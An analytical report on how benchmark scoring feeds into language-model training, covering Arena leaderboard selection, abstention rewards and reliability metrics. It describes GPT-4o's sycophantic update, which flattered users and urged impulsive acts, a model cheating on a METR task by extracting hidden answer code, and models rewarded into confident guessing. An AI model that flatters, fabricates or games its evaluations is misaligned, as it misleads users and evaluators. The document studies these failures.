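Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had been testing many versions at once. The researchers combined several data sources covering two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In battles collected from the site between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the arena for questions about images. They identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions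 may be wrong. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the arena, and the paper says Cohere's own experience there prompted the study.

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets a higher rating, partly because some variants really are more popular and partly because some are lucky with their voters. If the variants' measured ratings follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about two. The gain in points depends on how widely the measured ratings vary.

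The main dispute about the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was how much a model's rating rises when a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best. The simulation assumed variants with an average rating of 1200. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the original plot used an arbitrary spread of ratings unrelated to the arena. By LMArena's analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and this bias would disappear as new votes came in.

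Eleven points is roughly what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would look about 14 points better than it was. Variants usually differ, though, and if their true ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, picking the best of ten would gain about 40 points, of which about 37 would remain after any number of new votes. LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, but the developer still benefits from having picked the variant that voters like best.

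Singh and colleagues also tried this in the real arena. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that this was ordinary statistical noise, and the error margins do overlap widely. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though their error margins overlap slightly.

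LMArena defended the selection itself, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. The Decoder quotes it as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This defence is fair if votes measure what users need, but it is weaker where voters can't judge the answer, because they may then prefer the most persuasive variant.

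Singh and colleagues asked the arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit how many a developer could test, for example to three at a time. The 2026 rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither measure. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and they may withdraw a variant during testing. But since September 2025, a model that was tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4, but it still lets a developer pick the most popular of 27 variants, as long as it releases that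 one.

### Training on the arena's data

Each battle also gives a developer a real user's request. Singh and colleagues estimated how much of the arena's data each company had received from the share of battles its models appeared in. They put Google's share at 19.2% and OpenAI's at 20.4%, with another 29.7% going to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena complained that the paper undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree if both are counted.

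The shares were uneven partly because the arena showed some models more often. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to common kinds of battle. This evens out the influence of different kinds of battle on the ratings, but not the amount of data developers receive.

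Singh and colleagues tested how much arena data helped by training three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. The training differed only in the share of examples from arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from arena users.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
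|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the model's win rate, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that arena data improves arena results without making a model better in general. MMLU alone is weak evidence that the model didn't improve in general, since the training could have improved its conversation in ways that MMLU doesn't measure.

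LMArena objected that the result is not evidence about the live arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as judge. Arena has also argued that nobody can prepare for its questions because around 70% of each month's requests are new. However, a developer can learn what kind of answer wins without knowing the exact questions. Arena's own research has since provided evidence from the live arena, at least for images. In October 2026, Arena reported training image generators on five million arena votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live leaderboard.

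Votes are easy to use in training because the Bradley–Terry model can be used for both arena ratings and rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes both uses. The arena uses it to compare language models, while training from human feedback uses it to compare individual answers to a request, and an answer's estimated strength becomes its reward. Arena states in its current rules that it shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models.

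### When user approval became a reward

The Llama 4 episode is a case of selection. Meta tested many variants and advertised the score of one it had tuned to please people in conversation. This doesn't establish that Meta used arena votes as a reward in training. A few weeks later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and said it had used user approval in the training.

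OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The model became sycophantic, trying to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

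OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

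Increasing the weight on user approval can make training encourage flattery, even if neither signal changes in any other way. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 less than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.3 more on user approval. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.10 less overall and training discourages it. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores 0.05 more and training encourages it. With these invented numbers, the switch comes at 40%.

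OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Results looked good on its standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. The company judged the A/B test by aggregate measures, including thumbs-up rates and preferences between pairs of answers. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

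An average hides one disastrous answer in 1,000 by diluting it, but the flattery wasn't rare, and it raised the average because users approved of it. A tail metric built from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have missed it too, because the tenth of conversations that users rated worst would not include those in which the model flattered someone into a bad decision. Measuring that harm requires someone other than the user to judge the conversation, or a measurement taken later. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

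OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a release. It said it would stop a release based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when the A/B tests looked good.

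## How does the scoring of a benchmark reach the training objective?

A developer can put a benchmark's scoring rule directly into a model's reward, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. Scores also influence training indirectly, by affecting which data a developer collects, which versions of a model it keeps and which problems its researchers work on. The public evidence is strongest for the direct route.

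### Using the grader as the reward

According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the most popular reward in RLVR is a right-or-wrong check. With this reward, the training objective and a benchmark's accuracy score are the same formula applied to different problems. Some researchers have also built pass@k into the reward.

Researchers can easily test the effect of such a reward by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL*. When the reward counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, their models almost stopped giving that answer.

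The experiment can't show why developers chose this reward. A program that compares an answer with a known solution takes little compute and scores answers consistently, so it is useful for both testing and training. Developers might well reward correctness alone even if no leaderboard existed.

### Training on data that resembles the test

Training data can also come from the same kind of source as the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, inputs meant to get the model to do what OpenAI had trained it to refuse, written by automated attackers that included a model called GPT-Red. OpenAI had also used attacker models to generate training data, so it took half of each test's inputs from an attacker it had not used for that purpose. The model refused at high rates, which OpenAI attributes to its robustness training.

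The training probably raised the score, but that doesn't mean the test led OpenAI to collect the data. OpenAI wanted a model that resists jailbreaks, and it could have built both the test and the training data for that purpose. In the Cohere experiment, arena data doubled a model's win rate on an arena-like test. This shows how much a developer can gain from such data, but not which developers collected it to raise their scores.

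### Keeping the version that scores best

A score can shape a model without being part of any training reward. For example, Meta used Chatbot Arena scores to pick which variant to advertise, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update after it did well in an A/B test.

Developers can also hold a version back because of its scores. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The tests check, among other things, whether a model stays within its authorised limits. A pass mark creates a different incentive from a ranking because a developer gains nothing by scoring above it.

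There is good evidence that benchmark scores influence what gets released, because companies describe their own release decisions. Scores change the training objective only if the developer then alters the next training run, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode.

### Working on what gets publicised

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the model's scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar environments. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, reported that the model scored 63% with one set-up and 99% with a new adapter, the software that connects the model to the test. Someone had therefore worked on the conditions behind the publicised score. This is weak evidence about training, because the adapter doesn't change the model.

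Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the broader claim that developers in practice optimise scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they support it with no case study, and a decision about what to research leaves little public evidence.

### Why guessing always wins

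Researchers have studied one scoring rule closely enough to trace it from the benchmark to the trained model. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the persistence of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods, to this rule. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI.

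Before benchmarks play any role, a language model learns to imitate text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. A theory that extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the data contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these birthdays, but accuracy scores give developers a reason not to do this.

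Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability q of being right. Answering then has an expected score of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

while "I don't know" scores 0. Answering is better whenever q is above zero. If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, q is 1/365. On 1,000 such questions, guessing earns about 2.7 points and produces about 997 false birthdays. Admitting ignorance 1,000 times earns nothing.

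Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score from answering becomes

q − L(1 − q)

which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, the benchmark needs L/(1 + L) = t, and solving for L gives

L = t/(1 − t)

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. Thresholds of 50% and 90% need penalties of 1 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

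A score with this penalty is still an average-case metric, so it can still hide errors concentrated in one group of questions.

### How common the rule is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. The benchmarks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. Nine of the ten marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

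The tenth was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. They are told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. So on WildBench too, an invented answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample. HELM, the large collection of tests behind one of the four leaderboards, includes some that accept "I don't know", such as a test of social bias where it is often the correct answer. But the survey covered the tests that HELM displays first, and developers report many of the same ones when they release models.

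Kalai and colleagues doubted that more hallucination tests would help, because a model that abstains more often might score better on one of them but worse on all the accuracy tests. They proposed instead that the popular benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. Some school exams work this way, and the American SAT once did.

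### What a penalty does to a ranking

The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the second pair of rows, the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
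| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the scoring was not stated, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy when told that wrong answers carried no penalty, so its earlier deficit came from abstaining rather than from being able to answer fewer questions correctly.

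Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points, while the score with a penalty of 1 rose by 7 to 23 points. The remedy cut errors in all four models, but a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it.

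When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the researchers changed the remedy so that a model whose answers disagreed chose the better one instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering.

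### Training models to abstain

In the experiment at Meta, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of putting the penalty in the training reward rather than the benchmark. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two-way reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above 50%. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions. With retrieval, the model received documents that might contain the answer.

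| Model | Two-way reward: right / wrong / abstained | Three-way reward: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 28.6% / 70.6% / 0.8% | 18.6% / 12.9% / 68.5% |
| Llama, no retrieval | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 47.9% / 50.1% / 2.0% | 37.6% / 14.6% / 47.8% |
| Llama, with retrieval | 52.2% / 47.7% / 0.1% | 44.4% / 18.8% / 36.8% |

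In every row, training with the two-way reward gives the best accuracy, but training with the three-way reward gives the best score if each wrong answer cancels a right one. This is strong causal evidence that how the reward scores "I don't know" changes how often a model guesses.

GRPO compares the rewards of answers within a group. Under the two-way reward, an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer and less than a right one, so any group that contains a right answer makes abstention less likely, and no group makes it more likely. Under the three-way reward, groups where all the other answers are wrong make abstention more likely.

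Rewarding abstentions above wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that early in training, many of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. A model can then learn to abstain on everything, after which all its answers earn the same reward and learning stops. Wei and colleagues' models did not abstain on everything, but Qwen without retrieval abstained on 91% of MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and its share of right answers fell from 7.9% before training to 3.6%.

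Newer methods adjust the reward for abstention to try to prevent this. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, estimates how likely the model is to answer each question correctly and gives a smaller reward for abstaining on the easier ones. It reduces the abstention reward further if the model starts abstaining too much. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives an extra reward when the model abstains from an unanswerable question and correctly explains the problem with it. A small model trained this way abstained more appropriately and kept its performance on answerable questions.

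### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained for this with a method called RLCR. If c is the model's stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)²

A wrong answer earns −1 if the model gives it with full confidence and −0.01 if it gives it with 10% confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p as its confidence. That maximum is p², so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

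If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an unsure model could score better by giving a clearly wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, gave an accuracy of 63.0% and RLCR gave 62.1%. The typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR. On six other sets of questions, outside the model's training, ordinary training made its confidence less reliable, widening the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR narrowed it to 0.21.

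In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (October 2026) trained a model using a rule that Kalai and colleagues had suggested for benchmarks as the reward. This is the closest link between a proposed benchmark rule and a reward. Each question included a confidence target t, and the reward subtracted t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target.

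He and colleagues traced much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. In a group of eight answers where two abstain and six are wrong, abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong answers get −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, because the division cancels out the size of the penalty. Without the division, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25 for a penalty of 1, and +6.75 and −2.25 for a penalty of 9.

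Without the division, questions with high targets dominate the training, so He and colleagues gradually shrank the rewards for those questions as training went on. They scaled all the rewards at a given target by the same factor, which leaves the best decision unchanged.

The model learned to adjust to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still well short of the 90% target, so the model was still answering too often.

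### Does scoring explain why models guess?

Accuracy scores may push developers towards guessing, but they didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a model that often abstains. GPT-5-mini came out in 2025, when most popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, and it declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions. Wei and colleagues likewise changed their reward without waiting for any leaderboard to change.

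Kalai and colleagues themselves argue that hallucination begins when a model learns to imitate text. If so, scoring also can't be its origin, though it may still make the problem worse. Without retrieval, Llama gave wrong answers to 53.1% of Wei and colleagues' questions before training with the two-way reward and 63.3% after.

It is also difficult to set a single penalty that suits every use. Someone brainstorming may want a guess that is 20% likely to be right, while someone checking the load limit of a lift would not. This is one reason Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its own penalty, though they concede that real users rarely state one. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when its instructions changed, so a model's behaviour under a stated rule may be a poor guide to its behaviour without one. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions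 penalties and to bluff otherwise.

### Did the scoring change the training?

The proposal in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had some influence among researchers. Work by He and colleagues adopted its rule, and Wei and colleagues cite its argument about guessing. But Damani and colleagues had published RLCR in July 2025, two months before that paper appeared, and the idea of penalising errors so that a system can abstain goes back at least to 1970.

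The large developers offer less evidence. By early 2026 Anthropic was reporting a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a multilingual knowledge test on which the model answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than its predecessor.

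Later results were less favourable. In July, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. That drop would be surprising if the net score had strongly influenced Anthropic's training.

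If Anthropic's training changed along with the new scoring, the public record doesn't establish that the scoring caused the change. A company that wants fewer hallucinations has reason to change both its tests and its rewards. The proposal to change the popular leaderboards has also had little chance to work. In June 2026 the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one of them counted every refusal as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. Those refusals came from Anthropic's safety policies rather than from uncertainty.

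## How are rare, subgroup and run-to-run failures measured?

Evaluators can penalise wrong answers by rescoring existing results. Measuring rare, subgroup and run-to-run failures requires something an ordinary benchmark run doesn't provide, such as a group label for each task, repeated runs of the same task, or a very large number of trials, and each adds to the cost of evaluation.

### Accuracy on the worst group

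The classic example of worst-group accuracy comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. A model had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land, so a model could do well by looking at the background instead of the bird.

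The researchers divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. After ordinary training, which lowers the average error, a model classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group it did worst on.

Average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group can also move in opposite directions. Sagawa and colleagues tested models on identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and increased a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. With ordinary training, average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, while accuracy in the worst group fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. A developer choosing between these two models by average accuracy would have picked the one that was less accurate in the worst group.

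Sagawa and colleagues chose their groups based on shortcuts they already knew models take. In their third dataset, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" often appear in the contradictions, so they grouped the examples by correct answer and by whether they contained such a word. BERT, an early language model, scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst of the six groups.

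For a chatbot, the groups could be languages, dialects or kinds of user, but somebody has to label the requests. Labels based on the task are easier to get. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) divided 396 tasks by type of work and by how long a person would need, with 33 tasks in each of 12 groups. They tested ten open models as agents, which used tools to carry out the tasks. On software engineering, the average share of the work completed correctly fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Someone who wants an agent for long software jobs would learn little from the average over all 396 tasks.

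Small groups give noisy scores. If a model passes about half of 33 tasks, the standard error is about nine points, compared with 2.5 points for all 396 tasks. Halving the standard error in every group takes four times as many labelled tasks in each. Picking the lowest score also biases the result, as it does when CVaR is estimated from a few runs. With 20 groups of 100 tasks and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the lowest measured score will be about 84% on average.

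### Running the same task again

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, depends on both accuracy and consistency. A model that always fails is perfectly consistent but has a pass^k of zero. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define it, and arrived at four dimensions with twelve metrics:

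| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take those actions in the same order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
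| Safety | How often the agent obeys its rules, and how severe its violations are |

If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four of the five succeed and 0.04 if three do. The version published in 2026 corrects this calculation, which an earlier preprint misstated. Of the two imaginary models that average 90%, Fixed would score 1 because it always fails the same tasks, and Scattered would score 0.64 because it fails at random.

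Five runs are too few to measure consistency precisely. A task that an agent solves half the time has a true consistency of zero, but its measured consistency over five runs averages 0.2, because some sets of runs look consistent by chance. Scattered would score about 0.71 instead of its true 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the data and, in separate runs, made tools fail with a probability of 20%. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

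Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while outcome consistency remained low. Rabanser and colleagues think this pattern suggests that developers trained deliberately for calibration and safety. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same study, goes further and calls the improvement "evidence that intentional optimization works". The pattern is consistent with deliberate training, but the study didn't examine how any developer trained its models. Larger models also tended to be better calibrated and safer, so some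 of the improvement could be a by-product of making models bigger.

The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare, severe violations. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This is still an average-case metric. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of them. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

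Running each task five times costs five times as much as running it once, and testing rewordings, faults and format changes requires further runs. Repetition also does little to make the mean more precise if an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. With 26 tasks and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error can be as high as eight points no matter how often the agent repeats them. Running five times as many tasks once each would reduce it to 3.5 points but would not measure consistency.

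The study has other limits. It used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might give different results. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in models' choice of words wherever they could, which they note may overestimate reliability in settings where some randomness gives the best accuracy.

### Reliability on longer tasks

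Most customer-service tasks take people only minutes, and an agent may be less reliable on work that takes hours. Khanal and colleagues ran each of their 396 tasks three times with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs across all models. The models' ranking changed considerably between medium-length and very long tasks, so a ranking based on short tasks would be a poor guide to choosing an agent for long ones.

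One of Khanal and colleagues' metrics divides the variation in success rates between long tasks by the variation between short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middling ones. The researchers treat a high ratio as a sign of capability, because a model that fails almost every long task has very little variation on those tasks. The strongest models also had the highest rates of "meltdown", in which an agent starts using its tools incoherently, at up to 19%. They attribute this to the models' more ambitious plans. A developer who tried to lower the ratio or the meltdown rate could end up with a weaker model.

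Three runs give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability on any one task, because the measured success rate must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

The best-known measure of how success depends on task length comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert, not the model.

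METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizons are the values of t at which p equals 50% and 80%.

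A model's 50% and 80% horizons can differ greatly. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The ranking of models can also depend on which horizon is used. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, but o3 and Claude 4 Opus had the longest 80% horizon.

Extending GPT-5's curve in the same way would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

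The 80% horizon sets a higher standard, but it still averages success across tasks of a given length, so it doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. In METR's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% horizon may also add little to the 50% one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Giving every model the same β predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures than METR's original method, which gives each model its own β. If β is the same for every model, then every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the two horizons rank models identically.

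For recent models, even the 50% horizon is hard to measure. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

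Cheating also complicates measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

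Choices in the analysis also change the measured horizons. In March, METR (2026) explained that a correction to its curve-fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had no valid human timing, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than any single model's horizon.

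METR acknowledges that the tasks are also tidier than most paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured the estimated horizons directly. They were converted from scores on a different index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

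METR needs about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model. In theory they take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one or two weeks, because software breaks and people have to review runs that may involve cheating.

### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without a single harmful answer. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

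(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no harmful answers, the limit is about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials with no harmful answers, or about 474,000 if there is one.

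About 3,500 tasks are enough to measure an accuracy near 90% to within one percentage point, but that precision is useless for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Estimating such a rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires observing about 100 failures, which takes about ten million trials.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rabanser and colleagues' five runs of 26 τ-bench tasks give 130 trials per model. If an agent committed no severe violation in all 130, the upper limit on its violation rate would be 2.3% under the rule. The real uncertainty is greater, because five runs of one task are less informative than runs of five different tasks. The rule also explains why a 99% time horizon needs so many tasks. Showing that the failure rate at a given task length is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

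A grader also has to recognise the failures. If it misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, then 300,000 trials produce about 300 false alarms, which people have to check. If each trial is an agent task that costs a dollar, the test costs $300,000.

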